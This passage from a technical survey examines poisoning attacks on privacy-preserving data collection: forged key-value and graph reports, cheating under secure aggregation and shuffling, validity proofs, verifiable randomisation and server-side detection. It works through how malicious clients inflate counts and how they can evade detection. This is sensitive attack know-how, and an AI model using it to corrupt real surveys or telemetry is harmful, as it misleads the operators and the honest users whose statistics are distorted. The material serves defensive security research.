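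An app's average rating depends only on the clients who have the app, so an obscure app's rating is easy to change. Leaving noise and forgery aside for now, suppose 100 people have an app and rate it 0 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. If 100 fake clients claim to have it and give it the top rating, its apparent popularity doubles and its average rating rises to 0.5. If the app had 10,000 genuine owners, the same fake clients would raise its rating by only about 0.01.

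Forged reports make both effects larger. One of the protocols that Wu and colleagues attacked, PCKV-UE, extends OUE to key-value data. The client picks one of its keys at random and sends a row with one entry per key, each 1, −1 or 0. A malicious client can put a 1 at every target, which counts as having the app and liking it. By the protocol's formula, each such entry at ε = 1 adds 4.3 times as much to the target's popularity as a client that selects the target but randomises honestly. With ten targets, one forged row adds 43 times as much to their combined popularity.

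The attacker's goals of raising a target's popularity and raising its average rating can conflict, because the server divides by the estimated popularity to get the average rating. Wu and colleagues' attack finds the reports that raise popularity most, and chooses among them by their approximate effect on ratings. On several datasets, it substantially outperformed both random valid reports and input poisoning, in which fake clients claimed to have given a random target the highest rating.

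In PrivKVM, another protocol they attacked, honest clients can unintentionally help the attackers. The protocol runs in several rounds. In each round, a client checks one random key, and if it lacks that app, it substitutes the server's average rating from the previous round. This is meant to keep clients without the app from distorting the average. But if forged reports inflate the average in the first round, these honest clients will repeat the inflated figure in the next.

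Li and colleagues write that for key-value data, the usual privacy trade-off still holds for frequencies and may fail only for averages. Wu and colleagues' own analysis of PrivKVM contradicts the claim about frequencies. A smaller ε increases the attacker's frequency gain when there is one target, makes no difference when there are two, and reduces the gain when there are more.

The reason is that each report names a single key. If fake clients name their targets, the frequency formula gives each report a combined weight of

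1 + (2 − r)/(e^(ε/2) − 1)

votes for r targets, before allowing for their true popularity. As in kRR, the report adds extra votes to the target it names but takes votes from the others. With one target, the extra votes are pure profit, and at ε = 1 the report counts as about 2.5. With two, the gain and the loss cancel out. A single attacker goal can therefore produce either relationship between privacy and security, depending on how many targets it has and how many of them one report can support.

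Zhao and colleagues describe key-value data as two sets of averages: the share of clients who have each key, and the average of the key's value, counting clients who don't have it as zero. Dividing the second by the first gives the average rating among clients who have the key. They point out that clients with many items create a problem. If a client adds up one random sign for each of its m items, the sum can range from −m to m, so the server would have to accept very large reports, even though the sum for 100 items is usually between −20 and 20.

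Their protocol cuts off the rare large sums and corrects for the resulting bias. It limits the total error from q malicious clients out of n to about q√(dm)/(nε) for d keys, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues list no such limit for PrivKVM or the PCKV protocols. But this limit applies to the two sets of averages, not directly to the ratings. For a rare key, dividing by a small estimated frequency can turn a small error into a large one.

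### Invented edges in a graph

In a social network, each client knows its own connections. The server may want to count each person's connections, or the triangles, which are groups of three people who are all connected to one another. Under local differential privacy, a client can send a row of yes/no answers, one for every other person, after applying randomised response to each answer.

A client that skips the randomisation and answers "yes" to everything can appear to have more connections than there are people, about 15,800 in a network of 10,000 at ε = 1 per answer. If it instead claimed to be connected to everyone but randomised its answers honestly, the estimate would be 9,999 on average. The two attacks differ by the same factor of 1.6 as in an ordinary yes/no survey.

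Graphs differ from the other data in this section because every connection involves two clients. If a malicious client invents a connection to an honest one, the honest client's report can contradict it. Noise makes any single contradiction weak evidence, but the pattern becomes clear over many connections. At ε = 1, an honest client reports a connection that doesn't exist 27 per cent of the time and omits a real one equally often. If a malicious client invents 1,000 connections to honest clients, about 269 of those clients will report the connection, compared with about 731 if the connections were real. The standard deviation is only about 14 in either case.

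This check fails when both clients are malicious. A group of 100 malicious clients can invent 4,950 connections among themselves, which create 161,700 triangles, and no honest client has information that contradicts them. Because the attackers can do this with false data alone, the damage from input poisoning to triangle counts can grow with the cube of the number of malicious clients, and the usual baseline of m/n does not apply. The server also cannot make this check if, to reduce communication, it asks only one of the two clients about each connection.

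Li and colleagues outline an attack that would steer a graph statistic to a chosen value. The attacker first estimates the network's structure with a statistical model, then adds fake people and connections until the simulated statistic matches that value. They expect stronger privacy to make this attack less precise too, but did not test it.

The following table compares the attacks. The advantage is over malicious clients that lie about their data but run the randomiser honestly.

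| Statistic | What the attacker falsifies | Measured effect | Advantage over false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Randomised values and squares | Taxi data: aimed for 0.06 and 0.33, obtained 0.056 and 0.329 | Mean squared error about 30 per cent lower for the taxi mean and up to 50 per cent lower for variances; more targets within reach |
| Numerical distribution | Reports that support high values | Shift towards the upper end, smaller under Square Wave and server-assigned hashing | Depends on the protocol; shrinks as ε grows |
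| Range query | Marks in a tree, or hash functions and values for grids | Above about 15 per cent fake clients, HDG placed everyone in the target range | A fake client had 5 to 10 times a normal client's influence |
| Key-value data | A key and its value in the same report | Higher popularity and higher average value for the targets | Substantial in experiments; 4.3 times per target in PCKV-UE at ε = 1, by formula |
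| Graph statistics | Connections between clients | Li and colleagues' attack is untested | 1.6 times for one client's connections at ε = 1, by formula |

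## What can a false report do when the server sees only a total or a shuffled pile?

Most of the attacks described so far work even when the server can read every report. Under secure aggregation the server sees only a total, and in the shuffle model it sees only a mixed pile of anonymous messages, so it can't even reject an impossible number. Cryptographic proofs can restore that check for totals, but shuffled reports are harder to protect.

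### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 1, 0 and 1, and the server should learn only the total. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number below 10,000. One phone adds it to its report and the other subtracts it, and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000. A and B agree on 4,217, A and C on 8,036, and B and C on 1,590.

| Phone | Value | Masks | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
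| A | 1 | +4,217 +8,036 | 2,254 |
| B | 0 | −4,217 +1,590 | 7,373 |
| C | 1 | −8,036 −1,590 | 375 |

The reports add up to 10,002, which wraps around to 2. Each report on its own looks like a random number.

If C enters 5,000 instead of 1, its report becomes 5,374 and the total becomes 5,001. The server has no more reason to suspect 5,374 than 375. Clipping the reports would not help, because the masks would no longer cancel. A total of 5,001 from three phones is obviously wrong, but 5,000 extra votes among a million phones could easily go unnoticed.

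Even if the server knew C had cheated, it could not simply ignore C's report. The other two reports add up to 9,627 because they still contain the masks that A and B share with C. Practical protocols can remove the masks of a phone that drops out, but the server has to know which phone to exclude.

### Proving that a hidden number is allowed

In Prio, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's system, each client sends a validity proof along with the shares of its number. The proof shows the servers that the number is allowed without revealing it. To prove that a number is in range, the client writes it in binary.

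Suppose a survey asks each owner how many days they used an app last week. A client whose answer is 5 writes it as the bits 1, 0 and 1, which are worth 1, 2 and 4, and splits each bit between two servers. If all three hidden numbers are 0 or 1, the answer must lie between 0 and 7. The client therefore has to prove that each hidden number b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, even in arithmetic modulo a prime.

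The servers can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, but multiplying them is harder, so the client does the multiplication and the servers check it. A simplified version of the proof follows.

1. The client picks a random number and finds the polynomial f that equals this number at 0 and equals the three bits at 1, 2 and 3.
2. It computes h(t) = f(t)·(f(t) − 1). If it is honest, h is zero at 1, 2 and 3.
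3. It splits the random number and the coefficients of h between the servers, as it did with the bits.
4. The servers combine their shares of h(1), h(2) and h(3), and check that all three are zero.
5. They pick a random point r other than 1, 2 and 3, combine their shares of f(r) and h(r), and check that h(r) = f(r)·(f(r) − 1).

The random number from step 1 makes every value of f(r) equally likely, so f(r) reveals nothing about the bits.

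Suppose a client replaces the first bit with 5,000. Since 5,000 × 4,999 is not zero, the correct h fails in step 4. The client could invent a different h that is zero at all three points, but it would then differ from f(t)·(f(t) − 1). Two different polynomials of degree six or less agree at no more than six points, and with a 64-bit prime there are about 18 billion billion points to choose from, so step 5 almost always detects the false value.

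The client must not be able to predict r. A client who knows the servers' secret verification key can forge a proof for an invalid value, according to *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard based on this approach.

Most ranges do not fit a whole number of bits exactly. Eleven bits can represent any number of minutes in a day, but they also allow values up to 2,047. One solution is to change the value of the last bit. The first ten bits keep their usual values, from 1 to 512, which add up to 1,023. If the eleventh is worth 417 instead of 1,024, the largest possible total is 1,440, and every smaller whole number is still possible. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, specify range proofs that need only eleven hidden numbers for this range, half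 as many as in their earlier drafts.

A client can prove in the same way that it has marked exactly one item on a list. It proves that every entry is 0 or 1, and the servers add their shares of all the entries to check that the total is 1.

### What a valid report can still do

A validity proof limits each report's influence to that of one allowed value, but a client can still choose a false value and send many reports. One example in Geoghegan and colleagues' draft is a survey of heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. Suppose 9,900 honest clients report once each and have an average height of 170 cm, while one malicious client uploads 100 reports of 250 cm. The average rises by 0.8 cm, as much as if 100 separate clients had each sent one of those false reports. The servers can prevent this by authenticating clients and limiting how often each one reports. The draft does not require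 authentication, because an app whose users never log in has no obvious way to provide it.

If clients randomise their data before sending it, a validity proof cannot detect a forged report that the randomiser could have produced, so the report keeps its extra influence on the result. In the draft standard, the two servers can add noise to their shares of the total instead of having clients add it, so malicious clients cannot leave it out.

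Validity proofs also do not protect the result against the servers. Geoghegan and colleagues note that either server can change the total by any amount. However, the two servers would have to collude to read an individual client's value.

### Proofs for a single server

Many companies would rather run one server than find an independent partner to run the second. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) added input validation to secure aggregation with a single server. Its proofs can limit the largest entry in a client's vector, the number of nonzero entries, or the vector's length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

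These limits stop different attacks. Suppose a vector has 100 entries and the server limits each one to between −1 and 1. An attacker can set every entry to 1, which gives the vector a length of 10. If the server limits the length to 1 instead, the attacker can still put 1 in a single entry, but only 0.1 in each if it spreads the length equally over all 100. For a word count like Gboard's, the number of nonzero entries matters more. A limit of sixty nonzero entries, with none above 1, would enforce the cap on each phone's contribution, provided the phones sent their items without client-side noise.

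### Standards and systems in use

Apple, Google, Mozilla and the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group have used versions of Prio. Engineers from Divvi Up, the nonprofit's measurement service, began work on a common protocol with Cloudflare and Mozilla in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, adopted a first draft in March 2022.

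Geoghegan and colleagues' draft of the protocol had reached version 20 by 21 October 2026. The working group has agreed on the draft, but it still needs expert review, further revision and the publication of a document it depends on. Barnes and colleagues' specification of the underlying cryptography reached version 22 in August 2026. It comes from a related research group, which plans to publish it as an informational document rather than a standard. Companies are still building on the protocol. In May 2026, Wang and Patton (2026), from Apple and Cloudflare, proposed a way to set up new measurements within it in *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP*.

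Barnes and colleagues also describe a simpler version without validity proofs, which they consider tolerable in some cases, such as when clients run their software on trusted hardware. It is easier to deploy because the servers don't have to communicate with each other to check reports.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) announced a Google system in which each phone sends a single encrypted message, whereas earlier versions of Google's secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds. The server adds up the messages without decrypting them, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the noisy total. It all runs inside a trusted execution environment, but even an attacker who defeats the hardware protection cannot read individual data. Google plans to use the system to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that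 helps protect users from unwanted content, detects threats.

Gascón and Raykova do not discuss malicious clients. The protections they describe keep users' data confidential and let phones check that the server is running the right program. The omission is significant because the new system removes an opportunity to check the clients. In the version that Van Overveldt and Ramage described in 2025, the program inside the trusted environment decrypted each phone's words and could limit how much that phone contributed. In the new system, no program decrypts an individual report, so the server can enforce such a limit only if phones attach validity proofs or something equivalent.

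Related research on one-message protocols uses cryptographic proofs largely to check the server's work. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) improves Willow, a protocol in which a committee verifies that the server has combined the reports correctly. With 8 million clients, the proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes and the committee can verify it in under a second. But a correct sum can still include false values. The paper also identifies a gap in Willow's security proof. The protocol's zero-knowledge proofs have to meet a stricter requirement to rule out attacks in which a malicious client builds its own report from an honest client's encrypted one without knowing what it contains.

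### Noise that clients add together

If the clients can't trust any server to add the noise, they can each add a small part of it. Suppose 10,000 phones each hold a 0 or a 1, and the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 50. Each phone adds a random whole number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Secure aggregation hides the individual reports, so the noise only has to be large enough to protect the total.

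Unlike in randomised response, a malicious phone gains no votes by leaving out its noise, because the noise averages to zero and the server does not rescale anything.

Leaving out noise weakens everyone's privacy. If half the phones do it, the standard deviation of the noise in the total falls from 50 to about 35, which makes it easier to infer an honest person's answer from the total. In *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy in which honest clients add extra noise to make up for what others may leave out. To allow for half the phones being malicious, each honest phone would have to double the variance of its noise. If all the phones were honest, the noise in the total would then have a standard deviation of about 71 instead of 50.

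An attacker can distort the result by adding too much noise, because the server has to leave room for honest noise. An honest phone with a value of 1 may draw noise of 2 and report 3, so the server cannot require every report to be 0 or 1. If it accepts everything from −2 to 3, it will almost never reject an honest report, but a malicious phone can always send 3. One hundred such phones raise the count by up to 300, compared with 100 if they had lied about their data and added noise honestly. To remove this advantage, clients would also have to prove that they drew their noise at random.

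The problem is worse in small surveys. If only 100 phones have to produce the same total noise, the noise each one adds needs a standard deviation of 5. The server then has to accept reports of up to about 26 to avoid rejecting honest ones, so a single malicious phone can count as about 26 people out of 100. In some protocols, most clients add no noise and a random few add a lot, so the range check has to allow for the largest contribution even if there are millions of clients.

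### Why a shuffled pile is easy to stuff

Shuffling makes messages anonymous, which provides some privacy, so clients can add much less noise. Wang and colleagues explain that the error in a yes/no count can be around 1/ε, compared with √n/ε under local differential privacy. With a million clients and ε = 1, the error is about 1 instead of about 1,000, ignoring constants.

The most accurate protocols let clients send several messages. In one protocol for counting, each client sends its answer and occasionally a few extra messages as noise. The number of extra messages varies from client to client, so the server cannot tell how many messages it should receive. According to Wang and colleagues, a malicious client can in the worst case send about as many false bits as there are clients. In a survey of a million people, one client could change the count by about a million.

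This attack would be much harder under ordinary local differential privacy, where each report comes from a known account and the server can reject a second report from the same account. Requiring every client to send the same number of messages helps only partly. If a million clients should send three messages each and the server receives 3,005,000, it can detect the cheating but cannot identify which 5,000 messages to remove, so the attacker still ruins the survey.

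In other protocols, a client can cheat without sending extra messages. To compute a sum, for example, each client can split its value into several random messages that add up to it modulo some large number. An honest message can take any value, so the server can't detect cheating by checking messages one by one. A client that should contribute 0 or 1 can choose messages that add up to 5,000, and the shuffler mixes them with all the others.

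One existing protocol for estimating frequencies avoids these problems with blind signatures, which let a signer approve a message without seeing its content. The server can discard messages without a valid signature and still use the rest. This works only if every client sends a fixed number of messages from a limited set of possible values. Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to have the shuffler authenticate clients instead. They also reject running the survey twice and excluding anyone who cheats the first time, because attackers can wait until the second run to cheat.

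### Counting in ever smaller groups

Wang and colleagues' own defence lets the server detect extra messages and recover a usable result. It works for any query where the answer for two groups combined is the sum of their separate answers, such as counts, sums and frequencies. It arranges the clients in a binary tree, starting with one group of everyone and halving each group until each holds a single client. Every group runs the original protocol separately. The server then compares each group's result with the sum of its two halves' results, and replaces the group's result if the two differ too much.

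Suppose eight clients answer a yes/no question. Three of the seven honest clients hold a 1, all three in the first half of the tree. Client 6 is malicious and adds 5,000 in every group it belongs to. Ignoring noise, the server sees the following:

| Group | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Client 6 alone | 5,000 | 1 |
| Clients 5 and 6 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Clients 5 to 8 | 5,000 | 1 |
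| All eight clients | 5,003 | 4 |

A single client's count cannot be 5,000, so the server can cap it at 1. The count for the next group up then no longer equals the sum of its halves, so the server corrects that too. It repeats this correction up to the top, where the final count is 4, including 1 from client 6.

Noise makes the comparison less exact, so the server has to tolerate small differences between a group and its halves. An attacker can therefore add a few votes on each level without exceeding the limit. When the server replaces a result, it also adds up the noise from several smaller groups instead of using that from one large group. Both effects increase the error.

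The following table gives the guarantees for n clients when ε is constant, ignoring constant factors. For frequencies, "error" means the largest error on any item.

| Protocol | Messages per client | Error without an attacker | Error with one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original | Slightly more than 1 | Constant | Unlimited |
| Counting, with the tree | log n | Constant | log³ n |
| Frequencies, original | Constant | log n | Unlimited |
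| Frequencies, with blind signatures | 2, each as long as the list of items | log n | log n |
| Frequencies, with the tree | log n | log n | log³ n |

For frequencies, blind signatures give a better guarantee under attack, but the messages become very large when the list is long. The tree keeps messages short and works for more kinds of query. Its main drawback is that each client has to take part once per level, about 21 times in a survey of a million people.

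The error limit grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so the guarantee is strong only if there are few of them. For a million clients, log³ n is about 2,600 with natural logarithms and 7,900 with base two. The true error also depends on constants that the formula omits, and Wang and colleagues report that their experiments agree with the theory. If 1 per cent of the clients were malicious, the limit would exceed the total number of clients unless the constants were very small. With Prio's validity proofs and one report per client, the same 10,000 attackers could change the count by at most 10,000.

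## Can a client be made to compute honestly?

Under local differential privacy, proving that a report is in range or well formed can't stop output poisoning, because a forged report is usually one that an honest client could have sent. Ruling out output poisoning requires each client to prove that it drew its report at random with the prescribed probabilities.

Proving that the randomiser's program ran correctly is not enough, because a client that also supplies the random numbers can search for some that produce the report it wants and still give a valid proof. The client and server have to generate the numbers together, since a server that supplied them all could work back from the report to the true answer.

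### A hidden deck and a blind draw

Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa solved this problem for yes/no questions in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* (2004). One concern was political polls, where a voter who skips the prescribed lies gives their own candidate extra weight. Their main protocol works like a card draw. At ε = ln 3, a client whose true answer is yes prepares four face-down cards, three marked "yes" and one marked "no". The server picks one without the client learning which, and the client proves that the deck has three cards of one kind and one of the other.

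Kato and colleagues extended the method to kRR, OUE and OLH. Suppose a kRR survey has four items, A to D, and ε is again ln 3. An honest client reports its true item half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, so a deck of six cards is enough.

1. The client writes its true item on three cards and each other item on one, then shuffles them.
2. The server secretly chooses a position from 1 to 6 and sends three numbers that encode it. To decode them, the client would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.
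3. The client uses these numbers to lock each card separately, and sends all six. It can't change a card afterwards, and the server can open only the card at the position it chose. Cryptographers call this an oblivious transfer.
4. The client proves that every card names an item on the list, without revealing which.
5. It proves that the deck has the right mix of items.
6. If both proofs are valid, the server counts the card it opened as an ordinary kRR report.

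For step 5, A counts as 1, B as 4, C as 16 and D as 64. An honest deck adds up to 87, 93, 117 or 213, depending on the client's true item. The server can combine the six locked cards into a locked total, and the client proves that this total is one of the four permitted numbers. Six cards marked D would add up to 384, so the server would reject them.

Neither side controls which card is drawn, because the client arranges the cards without knowing which position the server chose, and the server chooses a position without knowing their order. A malicious client can still build the deck correctly around a false item, which is input poisoning.

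### What the proofs cost

The deck represents probabilities in whole cards, so a long list of items needs a large deck. With 100 items and ε = 1, the smallest useful deck has 101 cards, two for the true item and one for each of the others. The true item is then twice as likely as any other, although ε = 1 would allow it to be 2.7 times as likely, so the reports are noisier than necessary. A deck of 305 cards, with eight for the true item and three for each other item, comes close to the limit. A larger deck can be worse, though. With exactly 1,000 cards, the only deck that satisfies ε = 1 has ten cards for every item, including the true one, so the server learns nothing from the reports.

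Step 4 requires three numbers for every combination of card and item, or about 91,500 for the 305-card deck. Even at 32 bytes each, these numbers add about 3 megabytes to a report that would otherwise fit in one byte.

For OUE, the client prepares a separate deck of marked and blank cards for each item. At ε = 1, with 100 cards in each deck, the true item's deck has 50 marked cards and every other deck has 27. The client proves that exactly one deck has 50 marked cards and the rest have 27. The server then draws one card from each deck. OUE needs more data than kRR for decks of the same size, but it is accurate enough with smaller decks, so Kato and colleagues consider it more efficient for long lists.

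In the OLH version, the server chooses the hash function, and both sides then follow the kRR procedure with hash values instead of items. With four hash values at ε = 1, a deck of 17 cards is about as accurate as the 305-card deck in the kRR example, and step 4 takes only 204 numbers. Kato and colleagues' experiments don't show this reduction, because they used half as many hash values as items.

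An attacker can also exploit the OLH version, because the client sees the hash function before it commits to a value and can choose the value that the most targets hash to. With ten targets and four values, the client adds slightly more than two votes to the targets' combined total on average, even though it randomises honestly. If it had to choose its false item before seeing the function, it would add one.

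Kato and colleagues ran their tests on a workstation and found that time and bandwidth grew roughly in proportion to the number of items. They judged the overhead acceptable, but it might be too much for a phone on a mobile connection when the list of items is long.

### Clients that withhold unwelcome draws

Ambainis and colleagues hid the drawn card from the client because a client that saw it could break off the exchange whenever the result was unfavorable to it. Sun, Imola and He (2026) call this selective dropout in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*.

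Suppose each malicious client in a yes/no survey claims that its true answer is yes, randomises honestly, and sends the report only if it comes out as "yes". Every report the server receives has a valid proof, but at ε = 0.1 each malicious client still adds about 5.5 votes on average. It would add 1 if it had to send its report whatever the outcome, and 10.5 if it could forge the report, so the proofs remove only about half of a forger's influence.

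In kRR with 100 items and ε = 1, selective dropout is much weaker than forgery. A client that claims to hold the target draws it only 2.7 per cent of the time, so it adds about 1.6 votes on average, compared with 59 for a forged report. The server must limit each account to one attempt, because a client that could keep trying would eventually draw its target.

Hiding the result can take a lot of computation. Verity, a protocol that has the client compute on encrypted random numbers, took more than 20 minutes of computation on each side for a yes/no question, according to Sun, Imola and He. Ambainis and colleagues suggested starting with a version that needs less computation but reveals the result, and switching to the full protocol if too many clients quit partway through.

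Sun, Imola and He accept selective dropout and make the rest of the protocol efficient. The client first commits to its item and a random number, so it cannot change either after the server replies with a random number of its own. The client then combines the two numbers, computes its report from them, and sends the report with a proof. In tests this took less than half a second per client, although they measured the computing time on server hardware and only modelled the network.

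They found that the benefit depends on the randomiser. In RAPPOR, where a client randomises a row of marks much as in OUE, m clients can cause a total error of order md/(εn) over d items by forging reports, but only m√d/(εn) by dropping out selectively. For 100 items, that is a tenth as much, ignoring constants. A client that drops out selectively can only keep or discard a report it didn't choose, so the effects of different malicious clients partly cancel out.

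Cheu and colleagues' protocol with public random signs limits the error from forged reports to this lower level without proofs. At ε = 1 with 10 per cent malicious clients, its average error under forgery was at most 2.7 times that of a verified, compressed version of RAPPOR under selective dropout. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit of proofs by switching protocols, though the server must do more computation.

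### Moving the noise to the server

If clients don't add noise, they don't have to prove that they drew it correctly. Murakami and colleagues' protocols leave the noise to a shuffler, which their 2026 version runs in a trusted execution environment. They prove that n′ fake clients among n genuine ones can raise the combined estimated frequency of their targets by at most

n′/(n + n′) · (1 − f_T),

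where f_T is the targets' combined true frequency. This is exactly the gain from input poisoning. The proof is the same as in Murakami and colleagues' 2025 paper.

Each fake client's message names one item. The shuffler treats all messages alike, so each fake message counts as one vote on average, and a fake client can do no better than name a target. Suppose there are 950,000 genuine clients, 10 per cent of whom hold a target, and 50,000 fake ones. The targets then receive 95,000 genuine votes and 50,000 fake ones, or 145,000 out of a million. Their estimated share rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent, an increase of 4.5 points, which matches the formula.

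The trusted environment encrypts its memory, but the server's operator may still see which parts of memory the program uses and which branches it takes, and infer users' data from that. A simple program could hide these patterns by accessing every item's counter for every report, but with 100 million users and 100 million items this would take about 270 days. Murakami and colleagues' algorithms hide them in 2 to 14 hours, depending on the version, according to figures they corrected after finding an error in their code. Such a leak would endanger honest users' privacy but would not give malicious clients extra votes, as long as the program ran correctly.

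Google's confidential federated analytics also moves the addition of noise off the phone, along with the cap on how many words each phone contributes. In the system that Van Overveldt and Ramage describe, the phone's only tasks are to store words missing from its dictionary, encrypt them and upload them with a list of the processing steps it permits. A program in the trusted environment then applies the cap, counts the words, adds noise and drops words whose noisy counts fall below a threshold.

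Van Overveldt and Ramage present this as a privacy measure and do not discuss false reports, so its effect on poisoning has to be inferred. A modified keyboard app can upload any words, but so can an unmodified one if someone types them. Forging the upload should therefore give an attacker no advantage over typing false data, provided the server also limits how much one phone can add to the count for a single word. The method also has no rounds of prefixes, so an attacker can't eliminate all the words that share a prefix by displacing that prefix.

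The privacy guarantee limits what one malicious phone can do, because the server's program adds the noise and the phone cannot leave it out. At Google's setting of ε = ln 3 per device per week, one phone's upload can make any published list at most about three times as likely. This limit weakens quickly when phones work together, and for ten phones the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

The new system also finds rarer words. It discovered 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the old one took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. Because there is less noise, fewer phones are probably needed to get a false word into the results too.

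### Trusting the client's hardware

Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation as another way to enforce correct randomisation. A protected part of the client's device computes a fingerprint of the running program and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The server accepts a report only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the official software.

This can show that the official randomiser produced the report, but not that its input data were true. The program has to generate its random numbers inside the protected area, or a modified operating system could supply numbers that suit the attacker. It also has to encrypt the report before passing it to the rest of the device, so that the attacker can't read it and then decide whether to withhold it. The server has to limit how often it accepts reports from the same device.

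Client attestation requires more trust in hardware than a protected program on the server does. The server's operator has to secure a limited number of machines, while a malicious client has physical possession of its device and can attack the chip indefinitely. A client that extracts the signing key can sign any report. The damage is limited to one client's reports if every device has its own key, but could be much greater if many devices share one. Kato and colleagues count needing no special hardware as an advantage of their protocol.

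The scheme in *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) requires trust only in the part of the device that produces the raw data, such as the measuring unit of an electricity meter or a phone's GPS sensor. This part signs each reading. An ordinary app then randomises the reading and proves that its report came from signed data, without revealing the reading. Even a malicious app can't invent a reading or forge the randomisation.

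In tests, each client took less than two seconds to prepare a report, and the server took 5 to 7 milliseconds to check it. Checking reports from a million clients would therefore take about one and a half to two hours of server time. Each value required 200 to 485 bytes of communication, apart from a small one-time message. However, the client can still see its randomised result, so selective dropout remains possible.

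This is the only approach here that also prevents some input poisoning. It works only if a trusted component can authenticate the data, and an attacker can still tamper with what the component measures, for example by holding a heater next to a thermometer. For Gboard, a signature could at most prove that someone had pressed certain keys, and an attacker can press keys too.

### What honest computation leaves to the attacker

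| Approach | What a malicious client can still do | What the server has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden deck and blind draw | Choose a false item | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Joint random numbers, with a proof | Choose a false item; withhold unwelcome reports | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Signed data, with a proof | Tamper with what the component measures; withhold unwelcome reports | Cryptographic assumptions and the signing component |
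| Noise added by a protected program on the server | Choose a false item | The server's hardware and program |
| Attested client software | Feed it false data | Every client's hardware |

Except for signed data, these methods at best reduce output poisoning to input poisoning. Ambainis and colleagues argue that cryptography can't prevent a client from lying about its data or refusing to take part. They see this as a question of incentives and say that a survey's designer should make sure respondents have nothing to gain by lying.

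The reduction helps most when ε is small or the list is long. In Cao and colleagues' census experiment, it would have cut the attacker's gain by a factor of 24 to 55.

In a yes/no survey at ε = 4, by contrast, a client gains so little by forging its computation that verification would hardly be worthwhile. Verification also can't protect statistics that false data alone can ruin, such as a maximum or the number of triangles in a social network.

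If clients compute honestly, an attacker must control about 1 per cent of them to raise a rare item's estimated frequency by one percentage point, whatever the value of ε. In a survey of a million people, that means about 10,000 accounts. Most of these methods don't make accounts harder to obtain, although attestation and signed data can help if each account needs its own certified device.

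## Can the server detect false reports or correct for them?

Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware require new software on every client. The server can more easily examine the reports it already receives, then discard suspicious ones or correct the estimates. These methods can work well against attackers who don't account for them. An attacker who knows about them can often avoid them, but usually achieves a smaller gain.

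### Rescaling impossible estimates

The simplest correction that Cao and colleagues tested is normalisation, which turns the estimates into non-negative shares that sum to 1. The server subtracts the lowest estimate from all of them and divides each result by the new total. Cao and colleagues used this together with a method for detecting fake clients, described below. The following table shows the combined gain, in percentage points, for ten target cities in their census experiment, with ε = 1 and 5 per cent fake clients.

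| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | 272 | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OUE | 158 | 46 | About 0 | About 0 |
| OLH | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Normalisation removes the impossible figures but leaves most of the attack's effect. The ten cities still gain more than 40 points, compared with about 5 if the fake clients had only lied about where they live. Normalisation works much better against OUE reports filled in at random, where it cuts the gain from 50 points to 0.2. Random reports raise every item's estimate equally, so normalisation cancels the increase when it subtracts the lowest estimate.

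Normalisation also distorts honest results. Suppose the estimates for 100 items add up to 100 per cent and noise has pushed the lowest to −1 per cent. The server adds one point to each item, which raises the total to 200 per cent, then halves every estimate to bring the total back to 100. An item that 30 per cent of clients hold comes out at 15.5 per cent. Normalisation also cannot protect a list of heavy hitters, because it never changes the order of the items.

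### Marks in common

The detection method in the table relies on a pattern in the forged OUE reports, which all mark the same targets. At ε = 1, an honest client marks its own item with probability 1/2 and any other item with probability 0.269. The probability that it marks ten given items is therefore

0.5 × 0.269⁹, or about 1 in 270,000, if it holds one of them, and

0.269¹⁰, or about 1 in 500,000, if it holds none.

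At most one or two of the 389,894 genuine clients in the census data would be expected to mark all ten targets, but the attack adds about 20,500 fake clients that do. Cao and colleagues' rule, which aims to keep the risk of a false alarm below 1 per cent, flags a possible attack once 14 clients share the same ten marks.

Small sets of targets are harder to detect. About 28,000 honest clients would mark two given rare items by chance, and the fake clients would bring the total to 49,000. This is below the rule's limit of 57,000, which is set on the assumption that every client might hold one of the two items. With three targets, the total is about 28,000, which is above the limit of 16,000. This fits the experiments, in which detection worked for three or more targets but not for one or two.

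The server also has to find the suspicious set without knowing the targets. If only 0.1 per cent of clients are fake, about 390 of them share ten marks, far above the limit of 14. But a search for every set shared by 0.1 per cent of clients would return all 83 million possible sets of five cities, because each is that common by chance. A practical search has to ignore sets this rare, which may be why Cao and colleagues' detection failed at this share of fake clients. It also failed when each forged report left out some of the targets.

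The same method works on OLH if the server first lists the items that each report supports. In the experiments, it caught the attacker only when the attacker had three to five targets. With more targets, the attacker rarely found a hash function that covered all of them, so the forged reports had less in common. An attacker who searched longer would gain more but be easier to detect.

When the server searches for heavy hitters in rounds, it can run the same test in every round. This reduced the attacker's success rate from 100 per cent to zero with five targets, but the rate stayed at 100 per cent with ten.

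The server could also assign the hash functions itself, so that the attacker can't search for a favourable one. Cao and colleagues object that a dishonest server could choose a function that gives each item its own value and so learn which item a client holds. But the client still randomises the value before sending it, so the ε privacy guarantee holds whichever function the server chooses.

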